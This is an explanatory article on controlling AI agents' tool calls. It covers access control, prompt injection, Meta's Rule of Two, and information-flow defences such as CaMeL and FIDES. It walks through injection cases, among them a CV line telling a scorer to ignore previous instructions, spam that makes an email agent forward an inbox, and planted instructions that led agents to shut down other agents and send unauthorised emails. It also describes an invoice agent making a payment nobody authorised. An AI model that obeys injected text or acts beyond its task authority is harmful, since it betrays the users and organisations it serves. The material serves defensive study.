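# Governing what AI agents may transmit and modify

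## Why access rights do not settle what an agent may do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls software tools over several steps to complete a task. An agent can send an email, edit a file, update a customer record or pay a supplier, while a chatbot only returns text to its user. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as having at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions.

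Organisations already control what people and programs do in their systems by granting access rights and by reviewing changes to important systems before they go live. Both practices rely partly on someone judging whether an action belongs to the job. An employee judges this when acting, and a programmer when writing the software. An agent, however, chooses its actions as it works, from whatever its tools allow. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed rules and protocols for deciding whether to allow an agent's action before it takes effect.

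### How an agent acts

A language model produces text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". The running falls to the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which the tools operate. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts.
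2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments.
3. The harness runs the function (a database query, a file edit, a web request) and collects the output.
4. The harness adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README. The model first returns a tool call containing a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the call and the file's text to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

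Between the second and third steps, the proposed call is still data that has not been executed, and software outside the model can inspect it, refuse it or hold it for a decision. After the fourth step, the tool's output is part of the text from which the model produces its next call. An email, a web page or a comment in a source file can therefore change what the agent does next, even if its writer has no authority over the agent.

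Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems such as data sources and tools. An MCP server, the program on the tool's side, publishes a list of tools with their descriptions and arguments, and any compatible harness can read the list and call the tools. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

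The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how a tool call is sent but leaves open whether it should be. The specification's *Tools* section (2026) states that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In standards language, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so the builders of each harness choose how to follow it. A harness also does not automatically confine its tools. The sandbox Bolin describes, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

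### What counts as transmitting and modifying

These rules govern what an agent transmits and what it modifies. An agent transmits when it causes information to reach, by any route, a party or place that did not have it. It modifies when it changes state outside its own working context, such as a file, a record, a payment or a setting. This is close to what NIST calls a change to "external state". Neither definition depends on a tool's name or on whether its designer thought of it as reading or writing.

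Suppose an agent fetches a web page whose address ends in a customer's name and account number. Most software classes a fetch as a read, but the request transmits the name and number to the server's operator, even if no page comes back. The server probably also logs the request, which is strictly a modification, though a trivial one compared with the disclosure. Search queries and the arguments of any call to an outside tool raise the same problem. The MCP specification advises harness builders to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to avoid malicious or accidental leaks. It also warns tool developers against copying passwords or personal data into request headers, which network equipment along the way can read.

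When an agent adds a meeting with outside guests to a user's calendar, the same call changes the calendar and causes the calendar service to email the guests the title, the time and any text the agent put in the description. A policy that treats the tool as "writes to the user's own calendar" would cover the calendar change but not the email. Deleting the entry later would restore the calendar but would not take back information the guests had already read.

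The hardest case is the plain read, which transmits data but looks harmless because it changes nothing in the system that holds the record. The content reaches the agent's context and, where the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for corporate security officers, describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each outgoing message can limit what the agent sends, but this does not undo the read, and the content may still leave by another permitted path, such as the web address in the first case. A company can restore a damaged record from a backup, but it cannot reverse the disclosure of a record to an outsider. For the same reason, Surapani and colleagues count low-risk reads, along with high-consequence writes, among the calls that need authorisation.

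### Access control and change management

Access control determines which subjects may perform which operations on which resources. A subject is a person or a program, a resource is something such as a file, a database or a payment service, and a permission allows a subject one kind of operation on a resource. Authentication comes first and establishes who is making the request. Surapani and colleagues distinguish it from authorisation, since a system can identify the agent that sent a request and still have no grounds for allowing it. Under the principle of least privilege, each subject holds only the permissions that its work requires. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access at the moment of use instead of trusting a subject indefinitely after login. Role-based rules attach permissions to a job, so that everyone in accounts payable may submit payments. Attribute-based rules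 use facts about the subject, the resource, the action and the circumstances. For example, they may allow a clerk in accounts payable to submit payments of up to 5,000 dollars to approved vendors during working hours.

Change management governs alterations to a running system, such as a payroll database or a public website. An engineer who wants to alter a database setting files a request that states the change, the reason for it and how to reverse it. A colleague who did not propose the change reviews it, and someone responsible for the system approves or refuses it. The team then records what changed, when, and on whose approval, and keeps a rollback ready, such as a backup, the previous version of the software or a script that restores the old setting. The engineer may already have had the access rights to make the change, but the practice adds a second person's judgment on that particular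 change, which takes time an agent's loop does not normally allow for. Reversal is also less settled for agents than for ordinary software. In January 2026 NIST was still asking companies how far they had got with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for agents' unwanted actions.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An access check assumes that a request reflects what the requester was asked to do. Prompt injection undermines that assumption because the agent follows text in material it reads as if the text were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate has no access to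 the system, only to a document that the system will read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

The article's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by passing the form's contents to the database separately, as data, so that the database engine never interprets them as a command. A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its real instructions or by marking untrusted passages. David C argues, tentatively and from how the models work, that both measures impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and that prompt injection may therefore never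 have a complete fix. His practical advice does not depend on that conclusion. He recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and using safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can then do. For an agent with tools, he says the worst case is that an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, after a problem Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the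 billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Every check in that story worked as its designers intended. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from the company. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Blocking the directory's name would have broken legitimate requests. Adding conditions made matters worse, and the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote it out. A new command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities helped only until other programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would then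 have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing records.

Agents reproduce the problem in more than one form. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines one of them exactly. Let *R* be the set of pairs in which a subject has permission to access a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a resource for which

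(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

An employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has administrative access, fetches the list. The definition suggests checking the user's rights as well as the agent's, and allowing only actions that both are permitted to take.

That remedy can fail against prompt injection. Suppose an agent reads its user's email, and a stranger's message tells it to forward a confidential contract. The user has the right to open the contract and to send mail, and so does the agent acting for the user. Both pairs are in *R*. The stranger has no right to the contract, but is not a subject in the system and never faces a check. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues likewise treat prompt injection as a way around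 authorisation, in which an agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted content. They conclude that a decision about a tool call needs a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the call came from. An ordinary access list holds only permissions, so it cannot supply the second record.

### A permitted payment that nobody authorised

The salary request and the forwarded contract both involve someone who wants something they should not have. OpenAI's guide gives an example without such a person, in which a company uses an agent to process invoices. An employee would compare each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, and ask a manager about anything odd. Conventional software would apply fixed validation rules and stop at anything outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, and chooses among its tools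 when the information is incomplete.

Suppose the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service, which it needs for invoice processing, is about to lapse. An employee would recognise a renewal as a new commitment and escalate it, and conventional software would stop because it had no rule for the case. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. Each technical check can pass: the system has identified the agent, the agent is allowed to use the payment service, the vendor is on the approved list, and the amount is within the payment limit. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, with legal consequences, that nobody at the company had decided to sign.

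OpenAI writes, "A runtime credential is not task authority". A credential, such as a password or an access token, determines what an agent can technically do. Task authority is what the user or organisation has authorised it to do for a particular task. OpenAI's example is hypothetical and cites no incident or frequency, so it shows that the two can differ but not how often they do. The same gap can arise when an agent reads data. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project with a credential that covers many. The database treats a read of any of those projects as valid, even though the organisation considers only one to be part of the job.

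Narrower permissions would solve part of the problem. Millstone and colleagues accept that existing standards for narrower access tokens help, provided that the service issuing the token has the details of the assignment and every system behind it can enforce the limit. In the project case, a token for a single project would be enough. The renewal is harder to prevent through permissions. If the company removes the signing service from the list of approved vendors, the agent can no longer do its job of paying that vendor's ordinary invoices. Paying an approved invoice from the service and renewing with it may even produce the same tool call, with the same payee and amount. The difference is whether the company already owes the money, and that fact need not appear in the call.

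An attribute-based rule could distinguish routine invoices from a renewal if it required a purchase order number for each payment and checked that number in the purchasing system. Routine invoices would pass, but a renewal would have no approved order, so the system would hold it for a person to review, as OpenAI also recommends. Such a rule is still access control, but someone has to build the limits of the task into it. Information about those limits cannot come from the agent alone, because an agent that had already inferred that the renewal serves its task would enter "invoice processing" if the payment form had a field for the purpose.

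## Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The purchase-order check examines one payment at a time. A developer can also restrict an agent before it makes any call, by deciding which abilities it may hold together. On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule of this kind to limit the damage from prompt injection. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

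- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data, such as source code, company secrets or the settings of a production system.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model's input no longer includes the earlier text. An agent that needs all three properties within one session should not run autonomously. At a minimum, it should have a person approve its actions or have "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as provisional until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

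The reasoning is that the worst attacks require hostile text to reach the agent, and the agent to have access to something valuable and be able to act on it. Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", so the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. For example, no wording in an email can make an agent send data if the agent has no means of sending anything.

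### Email-Bot under each permitted pair

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, consults older messages and sends replies. A spam email tells it to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can succeed. Each permitted pair would prevent it at a different cost:

- With [BC], Email-Bot keeps the inbox and the ability to send, but processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The spam never enters its context. The user loses help with everyone else's mail, including a first message from a new client. The protection also depends on the list of senders, since a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.
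- With [AC], Email-Bot can read mail from anyone and send messages, but has no sensitive data or systems within reach. Meta suggests a test environment used for training. An injected instruction finds nothing worth stealing, but the user no longer has an assistant for their real inbox.
- With [AB], Email-Bot reads everything, but sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This keeps most of the product and gives up unattended replies to strangers. Hostile text could still cause it to send a confidential message to the wrong trusted recipient.

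Meta applies the same pairs to three other hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details for bookings, so it is an [AB] agent with limits on its actions. A person confirms each reservation or deposit. The assistant may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself. This address restriction stops an agent from leaking a customer's account number by writing it into the address of a page it fetches.

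A web research assistant is an [AC] agent. It fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses, so Meta runs the assistant's browser in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions and limits the private information it receives beyond the initial prompt. The assistant therefore can't research sites that require the user's login, and it can still transmit anything private in the prompt.

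The coding agent is a [BC] agent. It writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure and can change production systems, and its developers want few interruptions. Meta therefore proposes filtering everything that enters the agent's context by who wrote it ("author-lineage"), with people reviewing material that the filter wrongly blocks. A November commentary on the post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), doubts that this is practical, because most commits (recorded code changes) carry no cryptographic signature to prove who made them. A strict filter would also exclude much of the public documentation that programmers consult.

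In several of these designs, the agent keeps the third property. The travel assistant can still make bookings, and Email-Bot under [AB] can still send mail. Meta has narrowed what they can do and added a check, which makes them more useful than agents with no outward actions. But "deterministically" then applies less well, because a list of trusted recipients or a person reading drafts stops only the attacks they catch, whereas removing a tool stops every attack that needs it.

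Meta also allows an agent to change pairs within a session. An agent might begin as [AC] and browse the internet, then gain access to internal systems after the harness has disabled its communication. The switch has to be one-way because text from the web pages remains in the context. If the harness later restored communication, that text could cause the agent to send internal data to an attacker. Meta mentions only communication and omits the details for brevity. To satisfy the rule as written, the harness would also have to stop the agent from changing the internal systems. Otherwise, a web page the agent read earlier could cause it to delete an internal record.

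### The lethal trifecta and Chromium's Rule of 2

Meta names the "lethal trifecta" as one of two sources for its rule. The phrase comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He counts tools that load an image from the web or show the user a link to click as external communication, because they can carry stolen data out.

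Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories and report problems as "issues". The server let an agent read issues in public repositories, where an attacker could have filed them. It also gave the agent access to private repositories and could create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, in a way that exposed the private material. Installing this one server therefore gave an agent all three abilities. Willison says that vendors fixed most of the attacks reported against their products, usually by closing the route through which data left. No vendor can do that for users who combine tools from different suppliers.

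The other source is a rule for browser code. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Languages such as C and C++ are unsafe because a bug can corrupt the program's memory, and an attacker who supplies the right input may be able to exploit the corruption. Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025) dates the rule to 2019. The post linked it to the trifecta in August 2025, before Meta's rule appeared.

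Chrome's security team generally refuses a new feature that has all three properties. To remove one of them, the programmer can rewrite the feature in a memory-safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or obtain cryptographic proof that its input comes from a trusted company. The programmer can also convert a complicated input into a much simpler format inside a sandbox, so that the privileged program handles only the simple version. Chromium makes exceptions for some well-tested components and acknowledges existing violations. For example, its networking process on Windows is written in C++ and handles untrusted data without a sandbox by default.

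The analogy with agents is incomplete. Chromium's programmers can replace an unsafe programming language with a safe one, but an agent's developer has no equivalent replacement for the language model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Meta's version leaves developers with choices about the input and the agent's privileges, which it divides into what the agent can access [B] and what it can do [C].

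Meta's main addition to the trifecta is "change state", which extends the limits to what an agent may modify as well as what it may transmit. An agent that reads public web pages and can alter a production database, but cannot send data out, does not have the trifecta. An attacker could still use it to wipe the database. Under Meta's rule the agent has all three properties, because the database is a sensitive system and wiping it changes state. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta, his own concept, covers only data theft.

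### Willison's objection to [A] with [C]

Meta's diagram showed three overlapping circles and labelled each overlap of two circles "safe". Willison soon updated the same post to object that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private systems or data. He wrote that an exception for that pair would fix the problem but make the rule less simple.

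Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not affect critical security outcomes for its user. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" on the diagram's overlaps.

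An agent that sorts issues for an open-source project has [A], because anyone can file an issue, and [C], because it can delete files from the project's repository. The code is public and the agent holds no secrets, so if [B] meant only private data, the rule would permit the agent to work unsupervised. A stranger could then file an issue instructing it to delete the source code. On Ayzenberg's reading, the repository is a sensitive system because the project depends on it, so the agent has all three properties and must be supervised by a person or another reliable check. If the developer instead gives it a disposable copy of the repository, it is an [AC] agent again, and the developer can recover from a deletion by making another copy.

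Ayzenberg's reading fits the rule's wording, which mentions "sensitive systems", and it handles this case correctly. It also makes the rule harder to apply, because to decide whether an agent has [B], a developer must judge whether anything the agent can change is important, and checking for confidential files is not enough. Two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a repository with good backups counts as important. Under this reading, [AC] is lower risk largely by definition, since an agent that can damage something important also has [B] and no longer counts as [AC].

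His reply also considers only outcomes for the agent's user and leaves out harm to other people. Hostile text could cause the browsing assistant to submit thousands of spam messages through web forms, and its user might lose nothing. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule does not adequately address.

### Inboxes, personal agents and memory

The Email-Bot example treats spam as untrustworthy input and the inbox as private data, but the spam arrives in the inbox. The *Agents Rule of Two* commentary calls this the big problem, since the developer needs a way to tell the two kinds of mail apart. Willison also describes a tool that can read email as a perfect source of untrusted content, because an attacker can send it email. An agent with ordinary access to an inbox therefore has both [A] and [B] from the start, and the practical choice is how far to restrict [C].

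Even that restriction removes much of the value of many products. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers or servers, reached hundreds of thousands of active deployments within weeks in late 2025. OpenClaw combines all three parts of the trifecta. In its post, Meta concedes that the rule will not fit some sought-after uses well, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, and proposes research into "oversight agents" that could take over the supervision.

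Meta's own personal agent, Muse, now has a separate supervisor of roughly this sort. Muse went on sale in the United States in September 2026. It works across a person's accounts and has a web browser and a memory that lasts between conversations. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless an agent called Sentinel approves it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has authorised them before.

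*nanoMuse* (Liu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes the mechanism from Meta's public documents. Each process that runs a tool starts "clean" and becomes "tainted" when it reads user data. Only clean requests within a narrow policy pass without a prompt to the user. A permission can cover one action, a session or a task, expire after a set time, or stand indefinitely. When a request needs a password or similar secret, Muse holds only a substitute token, which the system replaces with the real credential after approval. This resembles the supervision that the Rule of Two requires for an agent with all three properties, although under a standing permission, no person reviews each action.

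Splitting the agent is another way to keep all three abilities in one product. *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes an Explore Agent that reads the untrusted material and passes short, bounded hints to a Safe Agent, which alone takes privileged actions. This is similar to Chromium's method of first simplifying an input in a sandbox. The hints still derive from untrusted text, so a misleading hint could influence the Safe Agent even if a full set of injected instructions could not get through.

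The rule applies to each session separately, which causes a further difficulty when an agent keeps notes between sessions. The *Agents Rule of Two* commentary questions whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. Its author guesses that it does not, but thinks the point would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. An [AB] agent might read a hostile web page and save part of it to memory. The next day, a new [BC] session, which can access and change internal systems, loads the note. Each session appears to satisfy the rule, yet the hostile text has reached an agent that can act on it. To prevent this, the developer would have to count saving the note as a change of state on the first day, or count the note as untrustworthy input on the second.

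*Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives a practical example of the risk, although in its test an outsider, rather than the agent or its owner, edited the document that the agent used to carry information between sessions. The agent followed the planted instructions and tried to shut down other agents, removed users from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. Starting a new session offers no protection when the new context loads text that an outsider can edit.

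Counting properties for a whole session also restricts more than necessary. Once an agent has read one untrusted page, the rule limits all its later actions in that session, including those the page did not affect. Systems that track the source of each value can be more selective.

### Meta's stated limits and the missing test

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other security principles, not a substitute. It also warns that a compliant design can fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. It does not claim that the rule protects against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or against milder results of prompt injection such as misinformation in an answer. The rule is therefore not meant to cover the unauthorised subscription renewal. If a company let its invoice agent read only documents from verified sources, the agent would comply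 with the rule as a [BC] agent but could still renew the subscription, because that error can occur without hostile text.

Experiments support the rule's premise that developers cannot rely on a model or a filter to stop prompt injection. Willison's post on Meta's rule also summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attackers that could adapt over many attempts. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Fixed attacks beat Spotlighting, which marks untrusted passages for the model, 28% of the time, for example, while automated adaptive attacks beat it 99% of the time. Human participants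 in a 500-person competition defeated every defence. Willison concluded that the Rule of Two was the best practical advice available without reliable defences.

Those results show that the tested defences were weak, but they do not measure how well the Rule of Two works. No known published experiment has tested the same agent on the same tasks with all three properties and then with each permitted pair, counting both successful attacks and completed tasks. Meta is not known to have revised the rule in 2026. The case for the rule still rests on the argument about breaking the chain, which is strongest where the developer removes a property completely. How much the rule limits what users can do with an agent has not been measured.

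## Tracking where data came from: CaMeL, FIDES and FORGE

A harness can restrict an agent more selectively than the Rule of Two does by labelling each piece of data with how far it is trusted or who may receive it, and checking the labels before each tool call. Security engineers call this information-flow control. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* presents it as a deterministic addition to probabilistic defences such as safety classifiers.

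Three systems apply the idea to agents. CaMeL has a model write the whole plan before it sees any outside data. FIDES lets the model plan as it goes, but hides untrusted data from it. FORGE leaves the agent as it is and judges each action from a record of the events that may have influenced that action. All three draw on two computer security models from the 1970s.

### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published their model in 1973 at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government. Every subject *s* (a person or program) and every object *o* (such as a file) has a confidentiality level, written *C*, on a scale such as public < secret < top secret. Two rules apply:

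- *s* may read *o* only if *C*(*o*) ≤ *C*(*s*), or "no read up".
- *s* may write to *o* only if *C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*o*), or "no write down".

Without the rule on writing, a clerk cleared for secret files could copy one into a public file. With both rules, information can move only to places that are at least as secret, however many people and programs handle it. The model therefore governs what subjects transmit but does little to protect the data from damage. A clerk with no clearance may overwrite a top-secret file, because doing so reveals nothing.

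Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, dealt with damage by reversing the inequalities. In his model each subject and object has an integrity level, *I*, which measures how far it can be trusted:

- *s* may read *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*).
- *s* may write to *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

Biba's model governs what programs may modify by preventing untrusted data from influencing trusted records, even through intermediaries. For example, a trusted payroll program may not read an anonymous web page, and a program that reads such pages may not write to the payroll.

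Fixed levels work poorly for agents. An assistant that may read its user's confidential files would need a high confidentiality level, and "no write down" would then stop it from emailing outsiders, even when the email contained nothing confidential. Information-flow systems for agents therefore label the data and determine what the agent may do based on the data it has used so far.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

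Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a design that Willison had proposed in 2023, the "Dual LLM pattern", which divides the agent's work between two language models. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that executes code step by step:

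1. The privileged model receives the user's request but none of the data that the tools return. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, for example to find an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a form that the plan specifies.
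3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values derive from which others. CaMeL's authors call the tags "capabilities", but unlike the capabilities Hardy preferred, they do not grant access to anything.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

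Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. This is the CaMeL paper's own example. An attacker has edited the notes and replaced Bob's address with another. The privileged model, which has not seen the notes, writes something like this:

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
name    = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
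address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, which is a valid email address. The attacker has changed where the plan's last step sends the file, without adding a step. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the email would go out. Willison, who designed that pattern, says he learned of this flaw from the CaMeL paper. In CaMeL, the interpreter has recorded that `address` derives from `notes`, which is untrusted. If the policy allows `send_email` only to recipients the user already trusts, the interpreter stops before the call and can ask the user to approve the address.

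The attacker could instead change the document's name so that Bob receives the wrong file. The rule about trusted recipients would not prevent this. Another policy could require that the recipient be allowed to read whatever the email contains, but the attacker could still choose any file that Bob is allowed to read.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) separates these two protections. CaMeL's plan gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that the user's request and other trusted information determine every path the agent can take. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but cannot add a new one. The agent also needs policies to guard against attacks on the data that passes through a valid plan, such as the false address.

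### Testing CaMeL on AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on all three systems comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates four settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack messaging. It has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment. Researchers pair these with tasks an attacker wants done and plant the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read. They measure how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds. The evaluations of FIDES and FORGE use a fixed form of attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. Fixed attacks make defences that rely on a model to resist hostile text look stronger than they are, but they are a fairer test of checks that ignore how the text is worded.

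*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, a case which CaMeL's stated threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching test counted the quotation as a successful attack.

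*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new runs of CaMeL with its policies switched off and on. With the policies off and MiMo-v2.5 as the model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With them on, every attack failed, but the agent's ability to complete tasks fell so much that the paper calls it a "utility collapse". The runs without policies also exposed a weakness in the plan itself. One user task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote the plan from the user's request alone, as CaMeL requires, but the plan contained a loop with a branch for each tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose which tools to run.

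CaMeL also has high overhead. *ToolFence* (2026), which adapted CaMeL to compare it with its own defence, attributes the overhead to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model for untrusted outputs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) left CaMeL out of tests on a benchmark several times larger than the original because running it there was impractical.

Another problem appears when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all using GPT-5.2 without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, an orchestrator summarised them and a notification agent sent the message. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator handled the records as untrusted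 values, which their privileged models never saw. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added sending the email to its plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, again with no policies. The difference from the 138 successes out of 141 is probably due to different attacks, since a fixed plan is much better at stopping attempts to add a step than attempts to change a value. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the most capable models.

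### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing earlier results. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or private. When the agent produces something from several sources, FIDES takes the more restrictive value in each part. The symbol ⊔ denotes this operation:

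(*i*₁, *c*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *c*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂)

where trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, and public ⊔ private = private. For a summary made from a private file that the company trusts and a public web page that it does not:

(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

The summary is more restricted than either source. The file's label prevents the agent from publishing it, and the page's label prevents the agent from relying on it for a consequential change. The summary's label stays the same even if the model did not use the file, because FIDES cannot reliably determine which inputs a model used.

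Confidentiality labels can also list the permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. FIDES takes the intersection of the lists, so a new source can remove readers but not add any.

FIDES then applies two policies. It allows an action with serious consequences only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted, which corresponds to Biba's concern. It releases information only if every recipient is a permitted reader, which corresponds to Bell and LaPadula's. The policy on readers alone does not stop an injected instruction from causing a call, but it limits what the call can disclose.

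These policies soon prevent an ordinary agent from doing most useful work, because the first untrusted email it reads makes its whole context untrusted, and it can then take no consequential action. FIDES therefore stores the email's untrusted fields in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model summarise its contents into a new variable. For example, when a user asks for a Slack message summarising three emails, the planning model never reads the emails, so its decision to send the message remains trusted even though the summary is untrusted.

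This doesn't work if the next step depends on what an email contains. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no and show only that answer to the planning model. The answer is still untrusted, but a yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may accept it. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and supply the details of the meeting.

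In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, not counting cases that Costa and colleagues removed because the benchmark misjudged them. Against FIDES without its policies, 21 succeeded, because nothing prevented the planning model from opening untrusted variables and continuing as usual. With the policies, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the basic agent. The researchers had labelled as untrusted every type of field that contains attacks in the benchmark, so the test shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often developers would get them right.

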